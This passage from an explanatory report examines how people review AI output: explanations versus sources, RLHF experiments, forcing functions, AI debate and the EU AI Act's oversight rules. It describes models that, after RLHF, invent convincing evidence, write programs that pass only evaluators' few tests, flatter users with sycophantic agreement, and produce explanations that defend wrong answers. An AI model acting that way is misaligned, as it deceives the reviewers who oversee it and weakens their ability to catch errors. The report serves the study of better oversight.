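However, each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the results may depend on the estimates as well as on how the screen presented them. The researchers deliberately used estimates of ordinary quality, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Better estimates could make the same displays more useful. For now, displaying uncertainty is a poor substitute for requiring the reviewer to open a link.

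### Passages and explanations

If reading a claim without judging it does harm, the screen should give the reviewer something to judge it against. A company could show her the original document, a few passages from it or an AI-written explanation of why the claim is correct. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared all three.

Researchers asked 162 Americans to check 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30% were wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant. The third group saw an explanation that they believed a different AI had written after checking the answer. In fact, the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer,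 though its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer, when judged correctly | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgments that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

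The last two rows follow from the overall figures if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so a company that measured only accuracy and speed would choose the explanations. But the people who read the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, and found the explanations more useful than people given the whole article found the article.

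The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the model was defending an answer while appearing to check it. But a reviewer who asks a system to explain its own answer is in much the same position, since the system will usually defend what it has just written. Passages from the source can contradict a false claim, but people shown passages also rejected about one in six right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people did best with the whole text.

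Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. *PaperTrail* reports that the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while the sources made them rely less on wrong answers and supported their use of right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also made people more wary, so a screen could point these out. The 2025 study recommends providing sources and highlighting inconsistencies, but says that designers should test both with users first.

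The figures from Irons and colleagues can replace the invented 90% in the example of the 200 claims.

| What the reviewers see | Errors caught among examined claims | Errors let through if unexamined claims pass | Errors let through if a second reviewer examines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | about 9 | about 2 |
| Three passages | 81% | about 10 | about 4 |
| Whole article | 74% | about 11 | about 5 |
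| AI explanation | 40% | about 15 | about 12 |

The second reviewer prevents about six errors when he reads passages, but only about three when he reads AI explanations. With passages, he would need about 44 minutes to check his 80 claims, at 33 seconds each, and the two reviewers together would wrongly reject nearly 30 true claims. A "checked" mark gives little assurance if the reviewer has read only a persuasive defence of the claim.

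### When approval trains the system

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect what a system writes later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people give convincing errors high ratings, this training can reward the model for making them.

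In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs from the models before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
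|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards based on judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, rewards based on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, rewards for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators usually tried.

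Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this training. The code had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The model that assigned rewards didn't see the passages. Training in these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and made other changes, including using a newer model, training on general chatbot preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

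The researchers who re-ran the experiment tested only one of its three settings and didn't repeat the evaluation with people. They also accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people. So the original experiment is good evidence that people approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model. It also suggests that anyone whose ratings will train a system should see the evidence as well as the argument.

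*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters prefer answers that agree with their premises, a model can learn that agreement is good in itself and then agree with false premises more often. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80% after RLHF, but misleading language also became more common.

### Room for doubt and time to check

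A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" forces an undecided reviewer to guess, as the experiments with an "unsure" button showed. A third button would let her pass the claim on to someone else, but she also needs to be able to use it without being penalized.

Wen and colleagues let evaluators express doubt, but paid them less for it. An evaluator who said there was a 50% chance that a program was correct got $2. One who had no idea but claimed to be certain would get $9 if right and $1 if wrong, or $5 on average. The researchers did this to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. An employer who counts approvals per hour gives reviewers a similar reason to hide their doubts. No experiment seems to have given people reviewing AI output an "unsure" or "not checked" button and measured how many errors get through.

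The case for limiting pace is similar. Reviewers would do better with fewer interruptions, whether distraction stops people from rejecting false statements or just makes them forget how the statements were labeled. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Cognitive load made the bias worse, but people also showed it when they had only one task. Removing the second task should therefore reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

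A limit on pace also has to account for how quickly new claims arrive. At the speed of people who checked answers against the whole article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 200 claims would take about two and a half hours. If the engineer slows down but reports keep arriving at the same rate, she will leave more of them unexamined. That is safer only if the screen marks those reports as unexamined and somebody else has time to read them.

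### Making reviewers think first

A procedure can require reviewers to do something before they accept an answer, instead of giving them more information. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. The best known is asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. If understanding an answer includes accepting it, a reviewer who already has a view is more likely to notice when the AI's answer conflicts with it. The step could help even if that theory is wrong, because reviewers can't rely on an answer they haven't seen.

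Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these steps in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog*, they found that such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating and complex.

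Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing steps may have made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many alerts that they stop responding to them.

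Ghosh and colleagues tried prompts on longer pieces of work by having 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered a prompt to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and a second answered a prompt about how the result would change if a step were different. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth answered neither.

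People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who considered a changed step accepted them most often (p = .008). But neither group differed significantly from the group without a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt was better than having none. In an analysis that adjusted for people's thinking styles and the difficulty of the tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without a prompt, the reverse of the raw results. Users thought the changed-step prompt was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably have picked the worse one.

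A first judgment also helps little when the reviewer knows nothing about the subject. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered a difficult question before discussing it with an AI system, yet they still raised the probability they gave to the system's preferred answer from 53% to 81%. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so made them defer less. But a guess gives a reviewer little reason to disagree with a system she believes knows more than she does. Guessing whether the tests had passed wouldn't help the engineer, but it would help her a good deal if the screen opened the test log first and showed her the AI's report only after she had entered the result.

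### Hearing the case against an answer

A reviewer needs both time and a reason to doubt a claim, and an opponent can supply the reason. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Its proponents hope people can recognise the better argument on questions they couldn't answer alone.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version with 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the AI system was right most of the time but not always, and its initial answer was right on three questions out of four. Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the system.

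People who had read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for people who hadn't read them. This difference could easily be chance, and neither group did better than the system alone, which got 75%. When the system was wrong, which is when an overseer is most useful, the people who had read the arguments were right more often than those who hadn't (p < .001), but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The group that had read the arguments gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average. A possible bonus of £6 for good questioning made no detectable difference.

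In 40 of the 72 transcripts where people overcame a wrong answer, they had drawn out contradictory statements, pieced together the truth from several questions, or both. This gives some support to pointing out inconsistencies. In the second experiment, people checked long AI answers by searching online, and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

Full debates have done somewhat better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). Among people who had a single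 AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The groups started from different points, which may make debate look better than it is. A group at 41% would rise to 50% even if the debate left everyone guessing at random, so more than half of the gain is weak evidence that debate helps. The final 57.6% is 53 of 92 people, too few to be confident that they did better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance.

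Combining several people's judgments seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question with each other afterwards added nothing. Across two of the experiments, 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. A manager could accept these confident judgments and send the rest to someone else, but the rest would be 72% of all judgments.

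AI judges can be more accurate than human ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

A critique is simpler to run than a debate because one system only has to look for faults in another's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Invented problems would matter more in the engineer's job than in these experiments. Half of the statements in Carro's debates were false, compared with perhaps one in a thousand of the engineer's reports. If a second system argued against every report, it would be wrong 999 times for each time it was right, and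 the engineer would soon ignore it. A critic that objected only when it could point to something in the test log would be more useful to her.

### A legal duty to guard against overreliance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, will soon require companies to design any high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively, with suitable tools in the interface. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Companies must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

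The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment left the human-oversight obligations for the listed uses unchanged. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

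The engineer's system probably falls outside these rules, since ordinary software development isn't on the list. For systems that are covered, the wording is loose enough that a company might try to meet the requirement about automation bias with a training session or a permanent notice that the system makes mistakes. A notice may help a little, but a reviewer can know that she tends to trust the system and still be unable to tell which of its claims is false.

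The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is similar to using a second reviewer in the example of the 200 claims, except that both people check the same match. Their checks are less useful if both read the same AI-written explanation, because it may mislead them in the same way.

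Technical standards could settle which screens and procedures are good enough, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the rules. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the rest.
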